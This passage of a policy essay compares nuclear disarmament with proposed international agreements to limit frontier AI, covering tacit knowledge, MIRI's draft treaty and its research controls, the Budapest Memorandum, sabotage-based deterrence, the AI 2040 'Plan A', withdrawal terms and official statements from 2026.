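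They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines, but still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured explosive power. One had tried to write a secret textbook on the craft but failed because the craft was "too dynamic". A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

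Some of the interviewees had seen what stopping practice did when the United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and the younger ones came to trust the computer programs more than was justified. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Weapons designers who opposed a test ban had a motive to stress their own irreplaceable judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. The length of the foreign projects is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them had to make their own uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb. Skill is also only one of many things a state needs. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists money, processing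 plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

A 1960s test at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, seems to suggest the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified material. They succeeded, but they never had to build the bomb, and most of the trouble in the real projects came during construction.

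A stronger reply is that governments can pay to preserve a skill. After the United States stopped testing, its laboratories got some of the world's fastest supercomputers and permission for underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, this helped them recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. A disarming state nervous about its rivals would want to do the same, so dismantling the bombs would not be enough. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) takes this position, treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole complex of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for.

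MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a state starting again would know the task is possible, which the first builders did not. They also concede that the nuclear power industry and makers of conventional explosives keep related skills in use, and that nobody can rule out a crude bomb that needs much less skill than the ones governments have built. They still claim that, after a long gap, rebuilding would be slow and large enough that other countries might notice in time. This seems right, but it is weaker than the main claim of their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), where they call the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong".

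People can also give up a technology they still understand. An opinion piece on Common Dreams gives the example of Project Orion, a plan for a rocket driven by a series of nuclear explosions, which physicists dropped even though they still knew the science. But hardly anyone wanted the rocket, while frontier AI is useful to nearly everyone who has it, so governments could not count on it falling out of use.

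### A disarmed world that still knows how

Jonathan Schell, an American writer on nuclear weapons, argued that the knowledge of how to build them, which seemed to make abolition impossible, would help to keep it stable. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that states give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A government tempted to cheat would be deterred by knowing that its rivals could rearm and retaliate. Schell called this weaponless deterrence.

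Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent decades on deterrence theory, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than the existing one. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) points out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and the war that began that year produced them. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that had made them before might need only weeks. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment. He argues that every responsible government would therefore keep some ready and assume that the others had too.

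Schelling wrote that in a world without nuclear weapons "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because in a serious one the countries that had given them up would race to rebuild. The first to finish could bomb the others' laboratories, or threaten to unless they let its agents in to search. Governments would foresee this, so they would keep rebuilding plans on high alert, hold practice drills and list enemy sites to strike.

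Schell and Schelling largely agree about what would survive disarmament, but they disagree about the period between one country's first rebuilt bomb and its rival's. Schell's idea works only if that period is too short, or the first few bombs too weak, for the winner of the race to exploit. Alex Bollfrass, replying in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), saw Schelling's case as resting on the "seemingly limitless power" of nuclear weapons. A government that doubted a handful of bombs could win a war would have less reason to race. Schelling also suggested, without much confidence, that both sides could avoid a race by agreeing to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections already in place.

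For AI, the equivalent race would be to retrain a deleted model or bring back a retired one. Schelling's fear applies quite well here. Unlike a rebuilt bomb, a restored model could help its owner develop a better one, so a short lead might grow. Schelling also worried that storing dismounted warheads in a few central places would give an enemy easy targets. Rules that gather AI chips into declared sites have the same drawback, because a rival could use the inspectors' list of sites to choose targets.

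Schell's idea fits AI less well. A government that rebuilt a bomb could threaten retaliation that everyone understands, but it is much less clear what it would threaten to do with a retrained model, or whether a rival would believe the threat.

But Schelling was comparing disarmament with more than sixty years in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war, and he did not want governments to trade that record for a nervous world without bombs. There is no such record to protect with AI, and the alternative to giving it up is a race that is already under way, so an agreement that left governments nervous might still be an improvement.

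### Which AI knowledge would fade

If every leading state kept an agreement to stop frontier work for ten years, the effect on what they know would differ between tacit and explicit knowledge, the two kinds MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish.

| Knowledge | Where it is | After ten years without frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers, textbooks, open-source code | Intact |
| Company secrets | Private code, records of experiments, staff memories | Intact wherever someone kept the files |
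| Engineers' skill | People who have run large training jobs | Rusty or gone, except where permitted work keeps it in practice |
| Model weights | Files | Intact, and usable if someone has the chips |

The published part of the knowledge includes the basic design of nearly all current language models, so no agreement could recall it. Company secrets are easier to contain, because fewer people have them. The most valuable are probably records of failed experiments, which let a developer avoid repeating them. A state could order its companies to delete these files, but outsiders would have as much trouble confirming the deletion as they would with model weights.

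Engineers' skill is the closest match to what the bomb designers described. It includes keeping thousands of chips working together, noticing early that a training run is going wrong, and guessing which results from small experiments will hold at a large scale. People would lose some of this skill in ten years, and the rest would apply to old hardware. But a new team would probably relearn the work faster than bomb designers could, because software engineers can test an idea in hours, while bomb designers had to wait for an expensive explosion. Companies would also keep running existing models and building specialized ones, which would preserve part of the skill, much as nuclear power stations preserve some of the skill needed to make bombs.

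Tacit knowledge offers the most protection in chipmaking. TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. MIRI's drafters think that if the world shut down its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Chipmaking skill might fade in that case, but the drafters prefer to keep the factories open under inspection.

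### Skill that fits in a file

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on the idea that if nobody can write down a designer's judgement, nobody can store or copy it, so it dies with the people who have it. This does not hold for AI models. A model that writes good training code has a skill that no engineer has turned into instructions and that researchers cannot read out of the weights, yet anyone who copies the weights gets all of it.

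Models already do much of the engineering at the leading companies. If a state disbanded its frontier teams and decided twenty years later to start again, its new engineers would have to learn by trial and error, as they would in a revived nuclear weapons program. But if the state had kept one strong model and the chips to run it, the model could start explaining methods and writing code the same day. Its knowledge would be twenty years old, but it would still suit the state's equally old chips.

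It is uncertain how much of the skill a model contains. Developers train models on text, code and tasks with answers they can check, which suits programming better than deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time. People still make many of those decisions. So a model probably already contains the routine engineering skill but only some of the judgement, and the share it contains grows with each release. A model also cannot replace the factory staff who make chips.

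A long pause in nuclear weapons work would make bombs harder to build because the experts would retire, but a long pause in AI would do less because a hidden copy of the weights would preserve much of the expertise. Published weights also give every country a permanent store of know-how. A state that wanted to surrender its AI knowledge would first have to surrender its models, and nobody can show that no copy remains.

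### What MIRI's draft would forbid

Governments can still agree not to add to what they know. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes this approach because its cap on training would allow stronger models every year if methods kept improving. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI, or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
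- ways of spreading training over many places so that it escapes monitoring, or of getting around the computation limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip design is on the list partly because more efficient chips reduce a data centre's electricity use, which makes it easier to hide. The article also covers approaches to AI outside today's machine learning if they would materially advance progress towards superintelligence.

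An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into controlled work, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work, which would have to stop. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work, or help anyone else to do it. The rule is this broad so that a company in one country could not hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, leaving no government responsible.

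The draft would keep research on specific uses legal, and encourages it. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, however small the gain, as well as all research on other approaches to AI.

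Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers working close to restricted research, punished violations and provided a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, tracking where those people work, and placing auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI laboratories.

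### Counting the people who know

Whether this could work depends partly on how many people the officials would have to watch. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 people credited on six well-known models and raised the figure to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little to count. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly thought to be critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model.

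The wider circles include about 70,000 attendees of the top AI conferences, around a million employees of the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions of people with some technical knowledge of AI. If officials interviewed the 5,000 once a year, they would hold about twenty interviews each working day, or 280 if they included every conference attendee. Two large governments could manage to interview the 5,000, although that is still about a hundred times the number of good American bomb designers in the late 1980s.

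These figures include only people who have the skill now, not students who could learn it from published papers. The drafters also concede that a project on an unconventional approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, which seems reasonable, but interviews are least likely to catch a small team with a new idea.

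The head counts also leave out AI models. An official can interview a researcher and check the researcher's employer, but can do neither with a copy of a strong model working on training methods in a data centre. The drafters wrote in 2025 that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. Existing models may now be strong enough for that difference to matter.

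A model is easier to watch than a person in one respect, because an operator can record every word it produces and inspectors can search the record. AI companies already scan for users who want help with biological weapons. But these records help only at monitored sites, and small clusters would escape monitoring.

### Secrecy, salaries and self-restraint

The nearest legal precedent for Article VIII is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their material secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, until the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The drafters see a model for their Research Controls division in the US agency that decides which nuclear information is secret.

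The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy went to court to stop it but eventually dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the attempt backfired because it drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of Morland's guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a secret report on bomb design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

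Atomic secrecy was easier to enforce than a ban on AI research would be, because in 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had learned it on a government project. AI know-how developed in private companies and at open conferences, and the drafters admit that this makes a ban harder. Their example of encryption is closer to AI, since it too is mathematics and software with many civilian uses. American arms regulations held back private work on encryption until 1996, when the government took it off the list of weapons. A state can therefore restrict such research for years, but it may give up once businesses and ordinary users want the results.

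The drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs. It was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The centre shows that governments can offer experts incentives as well as threats, which would matter if a treaty ended thousands of careers. Paying 5,000 people well would be cheap compared with the industry they would be leaving. But the Soviet scientists had lost their employer, while AI researchers would lose jobs at rich companies because governments had banned the work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where states such as Iran would have found their nuclear workforce if not among unemployed Soviet scientists. Employing former researchers would close off only one source of skill, since a determined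 state can train its own experts.

The third precedent is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists considered the risks of joining DNA from different organisms. It led to voluntary guidelines that banned some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes. This is good evidence that scientists will sometimes restrain themselves. However, the biologists gave up a few experiments and kept working in the field, and the rules were relaxed as the feared accidents did not happen. MIRI would ask frontier researchers to give up their main line of work, possibly for decades.

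Some researchers might agree to stop. MIRI's drafters point to a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people including researchers, that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and the public strongly backs it. But signing a statement is much easier than giving up a career, and not all of the signatories would have to stop their work.

### Free inquiry, vague lines and watched researchers

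MIRI's drafters accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as a practical necessity because, without it, chip monitoring would eventually have to extend to home computers. They hope the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts the goal, because governments that want to hold AI at a fixed level for decades cannot ignore research. It will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or manageable, since they would be giving up free inquiry to avoid a danger they do not see. The ban on publishing and teaching would face its hardest legal fight in the United States, where the *Progressive* case left the constitutional question open.

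The line between legal and illegal research would also be hard to draw, because Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly", "dramatically" and "materially". A method that makes a medical model more accurate may also make a general model more accurate, and its inventor may not know until someone tries it. Safety research has the same problem, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

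The drafters would have the Research Controls division explain the boundary, adjust it when circumstances changed and answer researchers' questions. That would help a scientist who asked in advance, but it would also let officials widen a ban without negotiating a new treaty. In the version on the book's website, the head of the agency could change the boundary immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, so work could become illegal halfway through an experiment. A published list of permitted methods, like the one MIRI wants for medium-sized training runs, would give researchers more certainty but slow progress in legitimate fields.

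The drafters' weakest reply is to the objection about surveillance. Officials would follow the careers of people who had broken no law, because of what those people know. Under the website version, officials would also track their whereabouts, though the later draft mentions only their employment. The drafters answer that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, shared control between countries and openness about the rules would limit abuse. Even if they are also right that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more, that would do little to help a researcher whose own government used the treaty as an excuse to watch them for criticizing it.

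The safeguards may also conflict with the purpose of the interviews. A researcher's home government could have an official present to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but someone who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it in front of that official. The drafters would protect people who report violations with anonymous channels, and with asylum and safe passage abroad for them and their families. Those protections would most help a researcher who could leave the country before anyone at home found out.

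## The order of steps, enforcement and the way out

A state that deletes its best models or hands over its chips before its rival does is weaker until the rival follows, and the rival may decide not to. A state that promises to act later gives others little reason to believe it. In 1946 each side wanted the other to concede first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It estimates that if both countries paused but held nobody else to the same limits, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

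Other states can try to cover that gap by promising to protect whoever gives something up. Ukraine accepted such a promise in 1994.

### Ukraine's warheads and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on Ukrainian territory. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical weapons. Ukraine's parliament had declared in July 1990 that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The missile crews also took their orders from Moscow, so the declaration's drafters thought Ukraine could not be fully independent while the missiles stayed.

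After independence, Ukraine hesitated to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, partly because many Russians disputed its right to Crimea. It claimed to own the warheads and wanted payment and protection in return for them. American officials took this to mean that Ukraine wanted to keep a deterrent against Russia, but Sinovets and Budjeryn found very little such thinking in Ukrainian records and interviews.

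*Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), describes the deal under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. In January 1994 the United States agreed to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and Russia agreed to send fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that November. On 5 December, in Budapest, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use or threaten force against it. Washington and London also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but the Americans offered only "assurances", because a guarantee would have implied that they would fight. By 1996 all the warheads were in Russia, according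 to the Belfer Center.

In an interview with Giacomo (2022), *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Mariana Budjeryn said the memorandum's clauses came almost word for word from earlier documents such as the UN Charter. The one addition was a duty to consult if a problem arose. Ukraine used it in March 2014, as Russian troops were taking Crimea. The American and British foreign ministers came to the meeting in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, did not, although he was in the city. Russia launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States sent well over $100 billion in aid over the next three years, which CISAC considers consistent with what American officials had told Ukraine in the 1990s.

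People still argue about whether Ukraine could have used the nuclear weapons it gave up. The German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* says that only Moscow could set them off because they had electronic locks called Permissive Action Links. Under a 1991 agreement, Ukraine's president was supposed to have a say in any launch through a special telephone line, but the Russian president and a Russian marshal held launch authority. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full control within 12 to 18 months.

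Budjeryn accepts that Ukraine could have gained control with some effort, but doubts that this would have helped. The missiles' ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more made them badly suited to threatening a neighbour. Soviet warheads were also thought to have short lives, and the factories that could replace them were mostly in Russia. Ukrainian officials looked into keeping some weapons and decided that the country could not afford the industry it would need. So Ukraine seems to have given up the possibility of a weak and expensive deterrent, which is less than critics of disarmament say it lost. Budjeryn still thinks disarming was right.

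Ukraine carried out its part of the bargain in a few years and had practically no way to reverse it, whereas Russia's part had no end date and Russia could break it whenever it found the consequences acceptable. A leading AI state that deleted its models would be less exposed than Ukraine, because it would keep its chips and could retrain within months. For the same reason, its rivals would find the deletion less reassuring than the shipment of warheads out of a country.

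The argument about the codes also matters for joint AI projects, because a country that hosted the data centre while its partners held most of the keys would be in roughly Ukraine's position in 1992. If the estimate of 12 to 18 months was right, it supports the view that such locks only slow a takeover.

King's College London argues that Ukraine's real loss was the chance to get concrete security guarantees. Budjeryn expects assurances like those Ukraine received to be worth much less in future negotiations. A government that gave up frontier AI would probably want its rivals to take matching steps, and it would want to know what would happen to any government that cheated.

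### Six stages on paper

An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty describes six stages leading to the full agreement. The drafters call this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | What a leading state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections; share limited data on chips | Some secrecy |
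| 2. Transparency | Exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and the location of data centres; announce large training runs in advance | More secrecy |
| 3. Commitments | Negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used | Secrecy, and some control over access to its sites |
| 4. Agreement | Bring the limits into force | New training above the cap, unmonitored clusters and much AI research |
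| 5. Preparation | Work on AI safety, misuse and economic disruption | Nothing new |
| 6. Superintelligence | Build it with the safeguards in place | Possibly sole control, if one monitored project does the work |

The two governments would trade only information and promises until the fourth stage. Both sides have data centres to report, so the exchange would be fairer than the one Henry Wallace criticized in 1946, but it could still embarrass Beijing. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An honest declaration would have to include them, and Washington might refuse to discuss anything else until China gave them up.

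*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a bargain much like the second stage, in which both governments declare large training runs in advance and let the other side check, but neither has to stop anything. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks this is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A government that expected to win for good would be worse off if it warned its rival, and it would have even less reason to accept the fourth stage.

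Negotiations over frontier AI could get stuck on inspections, as the nuclear test ban talks did in 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Technical evidence couldn't settle the number, because it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections.

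Daley expects AI to make this worse. As software gets better at spotting a forbidden training run, it also gets better at extracting secrets from the same data, so a country may become less willing to share that data. Daley suggests that specialists from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and AI negotiators could not wait that long.

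The drafters' order for the work after signature is more convincing. They would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of about 1,000 by the tenth day, and those of about 100 by the hundredth. This puts the most dangerous sites first, since 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's training cap in little more than a day, while 100 need almost four months. Their timetable leaves clusters of sixteen chips until the second year, although the draft gives states 120 days to find them all.

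### What would happen to a violator

A government accused of breaking MIRI's agreement would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up AI hardware.

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, when there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence or are about to. A member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Except in an emergency, it would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to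 treat a properly limited attack as aggression.

The drafters think the threat is central to the agreement and prefer to state it openly. They rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though lawyers dispute whether that right allows a state to strike first. Their precedents are Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with inspectors.

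Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a promise made years earlier not to be provoked would do little to restrain that country. The review procedure would not help much either, because the attacking state would decide for itself whether it had enough evidence, and the Executive Council would judge the attack only afterwards. The United States or China could also veto a finding against itself. Between these two countries, Article XII therefore mostly puts in writing a threat that each can already make.

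### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat can restrain the great powers without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

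Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state that won a race to superintelligence could dominate all the others, and one that lost control of it would endanger them too. In both cases rivals would have good reason to stop it, and might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs and go on to attack data centres. A government that expected this would not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond to particular acts, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

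They dismiss voluntary pauses because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger one, and because a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. These objections are fair, but they are weaker against MIRI's draft, which appeared eight months later and includes both inspections and a threat of force. They also warn against an American crash programme to build superintelligence in a desert compound, since satellites would find it easily and China would have a reason to attack it.

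Under MAIM a leading state would keep its models, chips and companies but give up some of its protection against attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the main projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage them. Miles Brundage's plan for a joint project begins with the opposite aim of building data centres that even a very capable state could not break into. Under MAIM, a country that built them would weaken deterrence.

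The closest nuclear precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying that the treaty stopped it from developing protection against terrorists and smaller hostile states (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

Deterrence also requires a line that everyone can see and a credible threat to act when someone crosses it. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but it is hard to say when a company's growing chip purchases become a national bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it, and some may not. It predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, since better chips and methods will keep changing what a state can do. It also warns that years of deterrence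 might make AI systems more dangerous, because each side would want systems that strongly favour it. The paper accepts that an open race also risks escalation.

MAIM seems most useful against a very large training run, which is visible and easy to disrupt. It offers no reason to give up a model that already exists. Governments would also have to keep threatening sabotage for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

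### Plan A: publish the research and let others catch up

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a plan that combines deterrence with a negotiated slowdown. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, the group has superintelligence arriving in 2030. The group recommends this course but does not expect events to follow it. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the group's view as being that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

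Plan A is close to the opposite of a joint laboratory. Companies would publish all their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world would catch up with the leaders. Governments would deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The plan would still protect model weights. In the story, companies resume building larger models in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the weights.

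A leading state that publishes its research gives up only its lead and keeps its capability. Publishing is harder to undo than deleting a model, but the state could stop publishing at any time and start building a new lead in secret, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice a missing paper than a missing warhead. The state's companies could also use their competitors' research.

Publication does solve one problem the American consultants identified in 1946, that inspectors cannot look for a method they have never heard of. If all research were public, inspectors would know roughly how much computation a dangerous model needs and could set their limits accordingly. Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to gain a large secret advantage and use it to seize power, which is one of the authors' main fears.

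Publishing the leaders' methods would also help cheats. Suppose those methods are a year ahead of everybody else's, and a year of progress cuts the computation a model needs to a third. On the day of publication, a hidden group with 1,000 chips could do what had previously taken 3,000. MIRI's draft would forbid publishing such methods for this reason. So Plan A is safe only if governments know where nearly all the large clusters are before they publish the methods.

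The plan could also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson, a critic whose argument appears in AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, compares the extra chips that companies would accumulate to "dry tinder". The rules would keep those chips away from the most dangerous research, but a government that broke the deal could quickly switch them to it. AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research computing to a tenth would slow the period of rapid self-improvement about sixfold (range 3.5 to 8). Giving the chips back to researchers would presumably undo most of that slowdown. The post suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power instead of methods, which would also be easier to enforce.

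In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Washington and Beijing would never agree on who gains. Plan A offers China published algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to refuse these concessions. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman is probably right that agreeing on who gains is the hardest part. Plan A admits that its authors know much more about AI than about politics, and it asks for research on how China's Communist Party would see the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the open research but says the plan has no actual procedure for making decisions.

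The authors compare their plan with "Plan S", an indefinite halt that would last at least several years; a cap on each country's chips; a single international laboratory with everyone else held well behind; and strict regulation at home before any treaty. They correctly point out that nobody has worked out these alternatives in as much detail. Writing a story is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it cannot show that the plan would work, because the authors decide what the governments in the story do. The authors also want more research into how often past agreements have decayed, and into why a much bigger deal might turn out differently.

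### How an agreement would end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, covers some of that history in a survey of eight agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them sets conditions for when its work would be finished. They mainly set out how a member may leave, and several members have left. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States left the missile defence treaty and has twice given notice to leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, though many states do not recognize that withdrawal. Eight agreements are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show that a great power can leave an arms treaty once it strongly wants what the treaty forbids.

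MIRI's drafters and Finke have proposed quite different endings for an AI agreement.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited | Five years, then up to two more if members agree |
| Conditions for loosening the limits | Suggested: years of success in making AI safe, expert agreement, strong controls on misuse, and one globally monitored project | A new organization proposes them during the five years, and members must accept them |
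| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a leaving state must surrender | Its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing |
| If members cannot agree | The limits stay | The agreement ends, unless they extend it |

The last row may matter most. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Under Finke's, a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke notes that companies expecting a lapse would use the remaining time to prepare, for example by building data centres.

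MIRI's proposal would make leaving worse for a state than staying. A departing state would have to ship its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. A small country might have to comply, but it is hard to see who could force the United States to. The drafters concede that leaving is hard to prevent in practice, citing North Korea, and they mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each side shut down the other's clusters. Finke, by contrast, expects a state that sees no lawful way out to be more likely to cheat.

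Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The notice period would also give the remaining members four months to respond to a departure. A leading state with 100,000 free chips would need less time than that to retrain a frontier model.

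Neither proposal has a good test of when it would be safe to continue. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about stronger systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts might judge best, but governments might not accept its judgement. MIRI would require a long record of success, but researchers would build that record on systems below the cap, while the question is whether systems above it are safe. Finke would put the limits in place first and write the conditions later. This is reasonable, though it leaves the hardest negotiation until governments can see who would gain from ending the agreement.

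MIRI's drafters also list a globally monitored project among the conditions for lifting the limits. Their rollback would therefore end in internationalization, and members would have to settle the questions they had postponed about voting and host countries.

### Companies and governments in December 2026

The leading companies now say they would support a slowdown if others joined it. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's June plan, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, went a little further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory safety rules in the United States. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic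 Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

These statements require little of anyone until somebody organizes the slowdown. Altman and Pachocki's June plan also aims to have AI do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would speed up the work that the organizer might need to slow. They argue that people need AI researchers to make progress on safety as well. Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop by itself when it cannot make a system safe enough, but OpenAI would decide when that is the case.

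Governments have said less. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said AI should be "always under human control". Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

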